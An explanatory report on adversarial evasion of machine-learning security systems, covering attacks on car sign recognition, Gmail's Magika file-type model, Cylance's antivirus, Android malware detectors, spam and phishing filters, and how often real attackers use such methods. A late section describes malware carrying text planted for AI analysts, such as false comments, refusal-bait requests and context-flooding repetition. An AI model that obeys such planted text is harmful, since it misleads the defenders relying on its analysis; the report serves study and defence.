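There appears to be no record of a malicious attack on a car's sign recognition on a public road. In every successful attack described above, researchers supplied the altered object, and they arranged any test that involved a real car. Accidental errors happen on ordinary journeys, and in Thatcham's figures they range from one in ten changes of speed limit for the best car to one in four for the worst. Few, if any, of the signs that cars meet at present seem to come from attackers, so nearly all the expected errors are accidental.

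Attacks and everyday errors overlap more in their causes than in their frequencies. Kia warns about signs attached to other vehicles, and a DiffSign poster on the back of a van would exploit much the same weakness. McAfee's tape resembles a damaged sign, and the projected checkerboard resembles a fence. RP2's stickers have no such everyday counterpart, because RP2 calculates their shapes and positions. McAfee's webcam classifier coped with stickers in random places and failed only when they were in the positions the attack required.

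Some repairs should work against both attacks and accidental errors. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham recommends better camera recognition, better map data and better ways of combining the two. If the map gives a limit of 35 mph and the camera reads 85, that is a good reason to distrust the camera, whether tape or mud caused the error. But the map doesn't contain temporary limits at roadworks, so the car has to rely on its camera there. Spatial memory protects against stickers that hide a sign for part of the approach, but it can also make a single false detection last until the car has passed the spot, whether a poster or an exit sign caused it.

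Testing a car on ordinary roads doesn't replace testing it against attacks. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, is introducing road tests of about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries. These should give a fair estimate of how often a car misreads ordinary signs. But the car would almost certainly never encounter a sticker designed for its detector, so it could score well and still miss a stop sign with such a sticker every time, as car 2 did.

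The lack of recorded attacks may be partly because attackers have little to gain. Someone who wants to cause a crash can remove or cover a stop sign, which works on human drivers as well as cars. Drivers can also overrule a wrong speed limit, though a fully driverless car has nobody to do so. Attacks could also have gone unnoticed. A driver who sees 85 on the display in a 35 zone can't tell from the display whether someone altered the sign, and misreadings are so common that few drivers would stop to check.

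## The file-type model in Gmail's malware scanner

An attacker who emails a malicious file controls every byte of it, whereas weather and camera angle can interfere with an attack on a road sign. But any changes must leave the file able to do harm when opened. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, got malware past Gmail's scanner by attacking a model that only identifies file types and has no part in judging whether a file is malicious. The researchers worked at Google and had the Gmail team's permission.

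### How a wrong file type lets malware through

Thorough malware scanning takes too much time and computing power to run on every attachment, so Gmail scans in stages. A quick check first compares the file with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. If nothing matches, one or more programs identify the file's type, and the type determines which specialised scanner examines it.

*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these programs, a small neural network of the same name. The network reads 1,536 bytes from a file of any size, 512 each from the start, middle and end. It uses these bytes to calculate a probability for each of 113 file types. It then returns the most probable type that clears the confidence threshold set for that type, or a generic label if none does.

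Suppose a PDF contains malicious code that the PDF scanner would detect. If Magika classifies the file as a Windows program, Gmail may send it to the scanner for Windows programs, which isn't built to find malicious code in PDFs. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which would be much harder.

### What Magika improved

According to *Magika* (2024), Google's announcement of the tool's public release, Magika identified file types 50% more accurately than Google's previous handwritten rules. This allowed Google to send 11% more files to its specialised AI document scanners and reduced the share of unidentified files to 3%. Nasr and colleagues report a 12% improvement in F1 score, which combines how often a tool is right when it names a type with the share of files of that type it finds.

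On a test set of 1.2 million files, Magika's average F1 score was 99%, while the best older tool scored 88% on the types it supported. The gain was largest for text formats such as scripts, and there was none for PDFs because the older tools already scored 100%. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that, in Gmail, Magika sent several million files a day to the scanners for Microsoft Office documents that those scanners would otherwise have missed. This improved security because the scanners can only detect malware in files they receive.

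### A file that still works

Attackers who target image classifiers usually try to keep their changes too small to see. An altered malware file only has to remain malicious and keep working. Nobody compares it with the original, and the recipient sees no difference between ten changed bytes inside a comment and a thousand.

The altered file must still work. One wrong byte can stop a program from running, whereas a picture with one altered pixel is still a picture. The operating system has to recognise the file, often from its opening bytes, such as "%PDF-1.5". The application that opens it then relies on lengths, pointers and checksums that agree with the rest of the contents.

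Nasr and colleagues therefore restricted their changes to "blind spots", bytes that an attacker can alter without affecting what the file does. A tool called Mitra finds them in 40 formats. A ZIP archive still opens if other data comes before it, so an attacker can fill the beginning of the file with anything. Most formats have room for comments or extra metadata, but some have only scattered bytes in obsolete fields or titles. In most common binary formats, the researchers could free more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes, far more than the attack needed.

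### Searching for the right bytes

Projected gradient descent changes each pixel's brightness a little at a time, but a small change in a byte's value often isn't a small change in what it means. The value 65 stands for the letter A and 66 for B, but B isn't a slightly stronger version of A. So the attacker has to swap whole values. There are $1{,}536 \times 255 = 391{,}680$ ways to change one of the bytes that Magika reads, and about 77 billion ways to change two.

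A method called greedy coordinate gradient, which researchers developed to attack language models, uses the gradient to narrow down the choice. It represents each byte as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its value. Let $L$ be a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to a wrong file type, and let $g_{i,v}$ be the slope of $L$ for the entry that marks value $v$ at position $i$. Replacing value $a$ with value $b$ turns one entry off and another on, so

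$$L(\text{after the swap}) \approx L(\text{before}) + g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}.$$

One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every possible swap. The estimates are rough, because a whole swap is not a small step, so the attack checks a selection of swaps by running the model. The version for Magika uses the slopes mainly to choose positions:

1. Calculate the gradient for the current file.
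2. Select the blind-spot positions with the steepest slopes.
3. Try other values at those positions, one swap at a time, and run the model on each result.
4. Keep the swap that gives the lowest loss.
5. Repeat until the model names a wrong type.

Suppose the drop in loss estimated from the slopes is 1.5 for one swap and 1.2 for another, but the actual drops are 0.3 and 1.1. The attack keeps the second swap and recalculates the slopes. It is "greedy" because it takes the best swap at each step without planning ahead, so it may miss a smaller set of changes that would also work.

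Nasr and colleagues first attacked 1,130 files, ten of each type, without requiring the altered files to work. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of them. They then required the files to keep working and tested seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. Reaching a 90% success rate now took 13 bytes, and with more changes the attack succeeded on every type. Thirteen bytes are under 1% of what Magika reads, and about three millionths of a five-megabyte file.

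These percentages measure how often Magika misidentified a file's type, not how often malware reached an inbox. The files came from Magika's own test set and were meant to be harmless. Using harmless files should make little difference to the attack on Magika, because a file's type doesn't depend on whether it is malicious. However, the files in the Gmail demonstration were the only ones that the researchers confirmed still behaved maliciously after being changed.

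### The attack on Gmail itself

The search needs Magika's parameters, which Google had published. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the same parameters, so they sent several samples through Gmail to check whether it behaved like the public version. It did, which made this a white-box attack on a production system. An attacker could do the whole search on a private computer and send Gmail only the finished file. Fratantonio and colleagues, who had not designed Magika to resist attack, had mentioned this risk in their paper on the model.

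The researchers had to get past more than Magika. Gmail blocks a file named "sample.exe", and it appeared to send anything ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, so they removed the extension from a malicious PDF. They had chosen one that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that the signature check wouldn't stop it, and they altered it to fool both Magika and the older file-type tools. Gmail delivered the file to another of their accounts.

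A file without an extension may not open on the victim's computer. This one opened in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but elsewhere the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension. The demonstration proves that the route existed, but one delivered file is little evidence of how often it would have worked. It also doesn't show that Gmail was easier to fool with Magika than without it, since the attacker still had to get past the older tools. Magika did give attackers a new component to target, and Gmail had come to depend on it for the file types that the older tools identified badly.

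### What a test on harmless files could not show

Fratantonio and colleagues split their 1.2 million test files into ten groups and found that accuracy averaged 99.19% and varied by only 0.03 points. This was a precise estimate of ordinary error on files like those in the test. But they had excluded any file from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that an antivirus engine had flagged as malicious, because malware is more likely to disguise its type. This made the labels more reliable but removed the kind of file that Gmail's scanner is meant to catch.

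Adding malware to the test would have shown how Magika handled disguises already in use. But neither that nor a larger sample of existing files could have revealed the 13-byte changes, because nobody had yet calculated a file to fool Magika. To find such errors, a tester has to start from a file that the model classifies correctly and search for a change that makes the model misclassify it.

Lagadec (2025), in *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*, added a few kilobytes of blank space to the start and end of more than 1,000 malicious PowerShell and JavaScript files, and Magika labelled every one as plain text. The version he tested read only the first and last 1,024 bytes of a file, so the blank space could push the script into the part it skipped. Ordinary scripts seldom begin with thousands of spaces, so testing on them would not reveal this failure.

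Lagadec, who works on malware detection, also describes an accidental failure. A colleague sent him a harmless text message that their company's scanner had blocked. The message was encoded in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Magika had labelled it a PowerShell script, and the PowerShell detector then flagged it as malicious. According to Lagadec, Magika had learned to associate Base64 with PowerShell, whose scripts often contain it. In his experience, ordinary files wrongly labelled as PowerShell are much more common than files deliberately built to be valid in several formats.

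In both the accident and the Gmail attack, the wrong file type led to the wrong scanner. The accident blocked a harmless message, while the attack let a harmful file through. Complaints about blocked mail would reveal the first kind of failure but not the second, because users don't report malware they haven't noticed.

### Defences that failed

A model with secret parameters can still be vulnerable to transfer attacks, so the obvious remedy of keeping Gmail's parameters secret might not be enough. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew Magika's design and training code, could collect similar data, and could train surrogate models. They then tried several ways of making Gmail's model differ from the public one.

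Retraining the network from different random starting values cut the success rate of the attack that changes ten bytes from 90% to 35%. But an attacker can train several surrogates and look for changes that fool all of them. With enough surrogates, this worked almost as well as attacking Gmail's model directly. Changing the network's architecture made transfer harder, but using surrogates with varied architectures again improved the attack.

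The researchers also had the private model read its 1,536 bytes from secret positions. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with different positions could still succeed more than 90% of the time. The attacker could reduce the work by sending test files and using the model's classifications to narrow down the likely positions.

Another defence, similarity unpairing, targets the reason that attacks transfer. The developer trains the public model to classify files correctly while making its slopes differ from those of the private model:

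$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, C_s.$$

$C_s$ measures how closely the two models' gradients align, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Training with this term barely affected accuracy and hindered attacks built using only the public model. An attacker who trained more models in the same way could again get around the defense.

Adversarial training worked only against attacks that changed no more bytes than those used in training. When attackers changed more, their success rate approached 100%. Training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. If the two-point loss carried over to the hundreds of billions of files that Google receives each week, it would mean billions of extra errors.

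### One round of encryption

Gmail's defence scrambles the 1,536 input bytes before the model reads them. It uses part of AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks with a secret key. Google trained the private model to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can train a surrogate with a different key, but the surrogate learns different patterns, so a byte that fools it is less likely to fool Gmail's model.

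Gmail's version of AES uses one round of scrambling. Full AES uses at least ten, which would destroy the patterns that the model relies on. In a standard AES round, changing one input byte alters only four of the 16 output bytes, so similar files still look somewhat alike afterwards. When Nasr and colleagues added more rounds, accuracy fell sharply. One round takes less than a microsecond per file.

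An attacker with 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key, succeeded against the defence only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. This isn't directly comparable with the 90% success rate for 13 bytes, because only the earlier attacker had the model's parameters. The better comparison is with simple retraining, where extra surrogates brought the attack close to full strength.

Attackers can also often change more than 1,000 bytes, not just fifty. Even random changes can fool the defended model if there are enough of them, and Nasr and colleagues think that ordinary errors may account for some of the remaining successes. An attacker can also try several altered files. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 67% of the time. The researchers aimed only to make Magika hard enough to fool that it was no longer the weakest part of the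 scanner.

### Open and closed models

Publishing Magika made the attack easier, but it also let researchers study the system and design a defence. Nasr and colleagues hope their work will encourage more open publication of security tools. They released the code for the defence but not for the attack, though universities may request it. The defence follows a principle from cryptography that the method can be public as long as the key is secret.

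The key protects only Google's private model. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), published a month after the attack paper, reports more than a million monthly downloads and mentions no protection against attack. Anyone who uses the published parameters to route files for malware scanning still faces white-box attacks, as Gmail did before the fix.

Keeping a model closed doesn't necessarily protect it either. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber defeated Cylance's antivirus product, whose AI model was encrypted. Cylance installed the model on its customers' computers, along with the decryption key. The researchers could load the model into their own small program and get a score for any file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless.

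The model used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on text in the file. It also came with a list of exceptions for particular programs, including the video game *Rocket League*. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added this exception after blocking the game by mistake, and had later retrained the model in a way that made it favour the game's text. If so, correcting that mistake helped make an attack possible.

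The researchers copied text from the game and added it to the end of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, which raised its score from −852 to +999. The added text doesn't affect how the program runs. About 60 kilobytes were enough, and when they added the text several times, 88.54% of 384 malicious files passed as harmless. The analysis, attack and write-up took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

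The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, reports in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that Cylance's own tests gave a lower success rate of 50%. Within days, Cylance issued a patch that removed the features easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber found that the attack still worked on the home edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected no easy solution, because attackers could probably still manipulate the remaining features enough to evade detection. Gmail's secret key is safer than Cylance's was because it stays on Google's servers.

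### When the model's features aren't bytes

Magika reads a file's bytes directly, so changing its input also changes the file. Many malware detectors instead use a summary of the file. A common summary for Android apps has 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks to read text messages or contains a certain command. An attacker may find from the gradient that changing the text-message feature from "yes" to "no" would help the malware evade detection, but the malware may need that permission to work. There may be no working app that matches the altered summary, a difficulty known as the inverse mapping problem.

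One way round it is to change the app itself and then recalculate its features. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) start with thousands of self-contained code fragments that earlier researchers took from harmless apps. Adding a fragment to malware changes some features from "no" to "yes" and removes nothing, so the malware should still work.

Their system, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step, the program either adds a fragment to the app or submits the app to the detector, which returns only "malicious" or "harmless". The program receives a reward for getting past the detector and a small penalty for each added fragment and each failed submission. It trains on a surrogate detector and can then attack a detector it was not trained on.

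Across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, REPLICANT got 78.8% of malware past the detector within 20 submissions, using 7.4 on average. The older attacks reached 56.6% to 65.2%. Apps that had already fooled the surrogate fooled the target only 43.3% of the time, so the learned method transferred much better than the apps it produced. But choosing at random which fragments to add and when to submit still succeeded 59.4% of the time, so much of the attack's strength evidently comes from being able to add harmless code and try again.

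McFadden and colleagues then used REPLICANT for adversarial training. After 15 rounds, a white-box version of REPLICANT succeeded against the hardened detectors only 9.9% of the time, and an older white-box attack succeeded 16.3% of the time. Training on the older attack instead left REPLICANT with a success rate of 62.4%. The protection also depended on the defender knowing which fragments the attacker had. When the researchers trained detectors against half the fragments and then gave the attacker all of them, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%.

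Malware detectors also get worse without any attack of this kind, because both harmless and malicious apps change over the years. Some of this distribution shift is itself the work of malware authors trying to avoid detection. The researchers compared ways of dealing with it over three years, using white-box attackers that had learned their methods before the period began:

| Training of the detector | Average F1 score over time | Attack success rate |
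|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates with new apps | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates with new apps | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates with new apps and attacked malware | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Monthly updates nearly doubled the ordinary score but left the detectors with almost no protection against attacks. Adversarial training did the reverse, and the detectors lost some of its protection when the researchers updated them with ordinary apps alone. Only updates with both ordinary and adversarial examples kept both scores near their best. However, the very low attack success rates depend on the attackers learning nothing new for three years. Attackers newly trained against hardened detectors had succeeded 9.9% of the time.

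## Phishing, spam and malware: what attackers do in the field

Researchers carried out the attacks on Gmail's scanner and the Android detectors. Spammers, phishers and malware authors attack similar systems for money, and were doing so long before anyone spoke of adversarial examples. The academic study of evasion started with spam. These attackers' methods still have little in common with projected gradient descent, and researchers and the people who run these systems disagree about how much that matters.

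### Good words in bad mail

Many early spam filters added up evidence from the words in a message. A naive Bayes filter calculates the score

$$s = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{good})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{good})},$$

where $w_i$ are the words in the message and the probabilities come from counts in old mail. A word that is more common in spam raises the score, and a word that is more common in good mail lowers it. The filter blocks the message if $s$ is above a threshold. Each word shifts the score by a fixed amount, whatever the other words are, so a spammer can leave the advertisement alone and add ordinary words until the score is low enough.

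Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how well this works in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Without feedback from the filter, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30. The difference may arise because testing finds words that lower the spam score more. For example, if a message scores 6 points above the threshold, a spammer needs 150 typical words from good mail that lower the score by 0.04 each, but only 30 words found by testing that lower it by 0.2 each.

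A year earlier, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had described spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. In a simplified version, each possible change $i$ to a message costs the spammer $c_i$ and lowers the score by $g_i$. If the message is $G$ points above the threshold, the spammer's best move is the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap:

$$\min_z \sum_i c_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i z_i \ge G, \quad z_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

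Here $z_i$ is 1 if the spammer makes change $i$. The spammer goes ahead only if the total cost is less than the value of a delivered message. The filter's designer can reverse this calculation. For a message that looks harmless, the filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into it, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. In tests on spam, this filter greatly outperformed an ordinary one. However, the model assumed that each side knew the other's costs and methods. It also assigned a cost to every change, whereas the fixed limit in image research assigns no cost to changes within the limit.

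### What phishing emails contain now

Phishers still use good words, along with many other tricks. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined 386 phishing emails from 2024 that users had reported to a French service. They ran each email through SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds up points for suspicious features, and estimated how each technique was associated with the score, controlling for the others.

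| Technique | Share of emails | Associated difference in spam score |
|---|---|---|
| Main text placed inside an image | 47.0% | −0.6 |
| Base64 encoding | 31.2% | −1.9 |
| Invalid HTML | 28.8% | +2.2 |
| Harmless plain-text version next to the malicious one | 21.0% | not significant |
| Invisible ordinary text | 15.3% | not significant |
| Invisible random characters | 15.1% | not significant |
| Words split by invisible formatting codes | 4.2% | not significant |
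| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | 0.3% | not significant |

The invisible ordinary text, which the phishers copied from sources such as news articles and Wikipedia, is a good word attack. It had no clear association with SpamAssassin's score, though a filter that learns from the words in a message might be easier to fool. The effect of putting text in an image is also uncertain, because its confidence interval just reaches zero.

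Invalid HTML was associated with a higher score, so it backfired as an evasion technique. Dalmiere and colleagues regard the invalid HTML as deliberate, but carelessness can also produce it. The sample is also biased because users can report only the mail that reached them, so it excludes emails that a filter blocked before delivery. None of the techniques in the table requires knowing a model's parameters.

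### Pages that confused a phishing detector

The best-known evidence about real attackers comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, who came from universities and companies such as Meta and Norton, asked a security company for the pages that were hard for its phishing detector to classify in July 2022.

The detector uses several image classifiers, such as one that identifies logos and another that looks for login forms, to check whether a web page imitates a well-known brand. A follow-up study, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), describes how such a system uses the resulting confidence score. The system blocks pages with high scores, lets through those with low scores, and sends the rest to human analysts.

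For the 40 most imitated domains, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that month. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100, or about 2%, that might be adversarial examples. The other 98% were unlike the training data (distribution shift), for example because a company had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background.

The tricks in those 100 pages were simple. The phishers changed the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped images in 20. They left the company's name out of 16 pages and the logo out of 13, including six pages with neither. Others stretched the logo, put patterns behind it or misspelled words such as "password". The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. Many of these changes stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used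 them for decades.

The queue of uncertain pages could give a misleading picture of attackers, though, because an attack that fully succeeds lowers the detector's confidence so far that the page never reaches the queue. Biggio's group had aimed for such low scores in 2013. The 100 pages therefore show attacks that only partly succeeded, and researchers looking at screenshots could also have missed faint changes to the pixels. But phishers had little information to guide a more precise attack, because the detector didn't reveal its score and they could learn that it had caught a page only when the address eventually appeared on a blocklist.

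A phishing page also has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others as suspicious. Most of the pages the company had supplied were badly made. A missing logo may help a page evade the detector, but it can also warn the victim, which limits how much a phisher can change the page.

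### Hiding the page from the scanner

Phishers can also avoid the classifier. With cloaking, a website shows the phishing page to likely victims and something harmless to automated scanners. In *PhishLumos*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) studied 6,020 phishing addresses from 103 campaigns between January 2023 and March 2025. Analysts at Japan's national computer emergency team had checked each address by hand, but automated scanners could not retrieve the phishing content for 77.0% of them because of cloaking or access errors. That share rose from 48.7% in 2023 to 95.4% in 2024.

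Some of these cases are not evasion. A "page not found" error may be a disguise, or the hosting company may already have removed the page. Chiba and colleagues classify 38.8% of cases as cloaking or deceptive redirection and 37.6% as pages that were unavailable or blocked the scanner. The second group could include both disguised pages and removed ones.

When a phishing site shows a classifier a harmless page, the classifier is correct to label it harmless. Adversarial training can't help, because the malicious content never reaches the model. When a page is missing, PhishLumos examines what surrounds the website, such as shared IP addresses and security certificates. Starting from a single web address, it covered 93% of a phishing campaign on average, and in the median case it did so about eight days before human experts had confirmed the campaign. It cost about $0.25 per web address.

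### Facebook's four layers

Research on evasion often assumes that one classifier decides whether to block an input. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a much longer process at Facebook, which checks for spam in four layers:

1. *Automation.* Is a script or bot performing the action?
2. *Access.* Is the account fake or stolen?
3. *Activity.* Does the account behave like a spammer's, for example by posting very quickly?
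4. *Application.* Does the content itself break the rules?

The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are mostly in the fourth layer. Suppose the first three layers stop 99% of a spammer's posts and the content classifier stops 80% of the rest, so that two posts in 1,000 get through. A perfect attack on the classifier would raise this to ten in 1,000. If the spammer instead used better accounts and a slower posting schedule to get 10% of posts past the first three layers, 20 in 1,000 would get through without any attack on the classifier.

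The system also gives attackers poor feedback. A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may lead to a ban one day and a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots) the next. An attack such as HopSkipJump, which needs many quick queries with consistent answers, would probably fail at the first layer.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that spammers can't easily avoid the early layers by posting less. A single spam post earns very little, so they have to post in bulk, which is easy to detect. This reasoning fits spammers who post for profit, such as sellers of counterfeit sunglasses, but it applies less well to someone who wants one particular video to spread and doesn't care about the cost.

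### Two contests

A 2021 contest tested what skilled attackers can do when they do receive feedback. Contestants had 42 days to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that each page kept its appearance but scored below 0.1 on seven phishing detectors, and they could see every score. The organisers ranked them by successful evasions and then by number of queries. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages.

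| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 |

Checking ten pages against seven detectors once takes 70 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used fewer than five times that number. They had considered using many queries to copy the detectors, but after seeing how few the leaders had used, they relied on their knowledge of web-page code. The third-placed contestant, who worked alone, also used expert knowledge and finished a month earlier.

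Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries, and the winners' method needed the fewest. But it may have taken two experts several weeks, while a script probably sent most of the fourth team's queries. A criminal who faced no query limit might well prefer the script.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a 2020 contest in which attackers had to disguise 50 malicious programs. The winners hid each one inside another program, and all 50 got past every detector. One of those detectors, which had extra protection against repeated queries, had won the defensive half of the contest and stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted. Both contests tested detectors alone, without the account checks and human reviewers used alongside them in a working service.

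### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Security teams now often give a language model the text from a suspicious file and ask what the file does. Some malware authors have responded by adding text meant for the model. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that Cisco's security group Talos found 84 malware samples containing such text, from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026.

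The first was a simple script with a comment, addressed to AI tools, that falsely described what the script did. Computers ignore comments when running a program, so adding one takes the attacker almost no effort. Over the next 15 months, Talos found an identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four different attackers.

In Talos's tests, the best of these techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. It takes only a few lines of text, but the model has to be able to read them, so an ordinary search can find them too. A defender could also run the analysis several times and block the file if any run raises an alarm. With three independent runs, the attacker's chance would fall to $0.35^3$, or about 4%, though runs of the same model on the same file are unlikely to be fully independent.

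Another approach exploits a model's safety training. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script included a comment with a request that language models typically refuse, apparently so that an AI scanner would stop before reaching the malicious code. ESET also mentions a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the amount of text a model can process at once.

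These attacks would be prompt injection under the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, where evasion applies only to predictive AI. The target here is a generative model that receives its instructions and the suspicious file as one stream of text. The injection is indirect because the attacker plants the text in a file that somebody else gives to the model. ESET also calls its case prompt injection.

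Unlike NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues propose using "evasion" for the attacker's goal of getting something malicious past a detector, whatever the method. But NIST's distinction is useful when choosing a fix. Fetterman recommends building tools that treat all text in a sample as evidence and never as instructions. If a model refuses to answer, the tool should treat the file as unexamined, because a refusal harms the defender only if the system then counts the file as clean.

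### The incident record

Public databases contain very few evasion attacks of the kind that researchers study. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In slides for the 2023 conference version of their paper, they say they found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples or involving gradients.

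A keyword search can easily miss relevant cases, because a news report about a child with drawn-on stubble is unlikely to use either term. For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen searched more broadly. In November 2023, they searched six databases for reliably reported cases in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. Only six incidents met every condition. Another 27 met most of them, and eight reports had too little detail to judge.

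At least two of the six were evasion attacks in the broad sense. In one, people made small changes to posts with false claims about COVID-19 to get them past Facebook's filters. In the other, people uploaded many versions of a suicide video to get past TikTok's moderation. In a third, which was close to evasion, criminals hijacked a camera feed to get past facial recognition in a Chinese tax system and issued fraudulent invoices worth $77 million. The other three were the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a prompt injection against a Twitter bot, and malicious code in a software library.

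Other collections contain just as few cases. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, combined earlier reports with new ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Published accounts often left out crucial information about the company and the application. The Next Web (2021) reported that the US National Vulnerability Database had no entry on adversarial examples among more than 145,000 records. But the CERT Coordination Center had published its warning about Cylance's antivirus model in 2019, so the lack of entries doesn't mean that no weaknesses had been found.

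As of late 2026, there still appears to be no public report of a criminal using gradients to evade a deployed model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack, but it relies on the work of Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search. The cases from Talos and ESET show that attackers now deliberately target AI models, but they use plain text.

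### The cheapest route

The usual explanation is that attackers don't calculate gradients because easier methods work. Gilmer and colleagues made this point about stop signs in 2018, noting that someone who wants a car to miss one can knock it over. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that calculating an adversarial example for a malware attack takes less work than building a tool that produces varied files with no common feature for defenders to recognise. He expected that Sophos could block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale.

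The argument can be put as a sum. If a phishing page gets through with probability $p$ and is then worth $V$, the expected profit per page is

$$pV - c - \frac{F}{n},$$

where $c$ is the cost of making one page, $F$ is the cost of developing the method and $n$ is the number of pages that use it. Suppose that $V$ is $500 and each page costs $5 to make. Blurring the logo needs no development, and if it works 30% of the time, it earns $145 per page. A calculated attack that works 90% of the time but costs $50,000 to develop loses $55 per page over 100 pages. Over 1,000 pages it earns $395. The sophisticated method therefore pays only at scale, where a defender has the best chance of noticing what the pages have in common.

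Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) apply similar reasoning to defenders in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They argue that many threats don't justify the cost and lost accuracy of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or because a measure outside the model, such as Facebook's limits on automated accounts, works better. They accept that some applications need a robust model.

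Researchers who study sophisticated attacks reply that the record contains only attacks that somebody noticed. Anyone can see a blurred logo in a screenshot, but a sophisticated attack that succeeds may leave nothing to report. The lack of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence against such attacks than it seems, though it is not evidence that they are happening.

Calculated attacks could also become cheaper. If developing the one in the example cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, it would become a better investment than the blurred logo after 17 pages instead of 167. AI agents have already broken some published image defences for a few dollars each, as Carlini and colleagues found. Criminals can also share methods. Phishing kits with cloaking built in are widely available, so a buyer doesn't need to know how cloaking works.

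Gradients may already be the easiest way to attack some systems, such as the file-type model in Gmail's scanner, whose parameters are published. Even against that model, attackers had a cruder option for scripts, since Lagadec had fooled a version of it with blank space. Nasr and colleagues also point out that criminals could run much the same search without gradients, by trying changes at random and keeping the best one.

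Intrusion detectors are at the other extreme because, according to the 2026 paper on these systems, outsiders have neither the model's parameters nor a way to query it. The measurements the model uses are also closely linked, so an attacker can't change one without affecting others. The paper considers blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, the most practical attack. Among image services that do accept queries, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, 2025) found that attacks on live cloud services work less well than papers claim. Similarly, most of the published sign attacks failed on commercial cars.

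Part of the disagreement comes from what each side studies. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested image data, but only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and only 20% experimented on real systems. Battista Biggio, who helped discover the 2013 attacks, replied to Berlin that the research showed that models learn something other than what people expect, and had never aimed to defeat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both were right, since Berlin was thinking of attacks at scale and researchers often think of a single careful attacker.

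### What practitioners report

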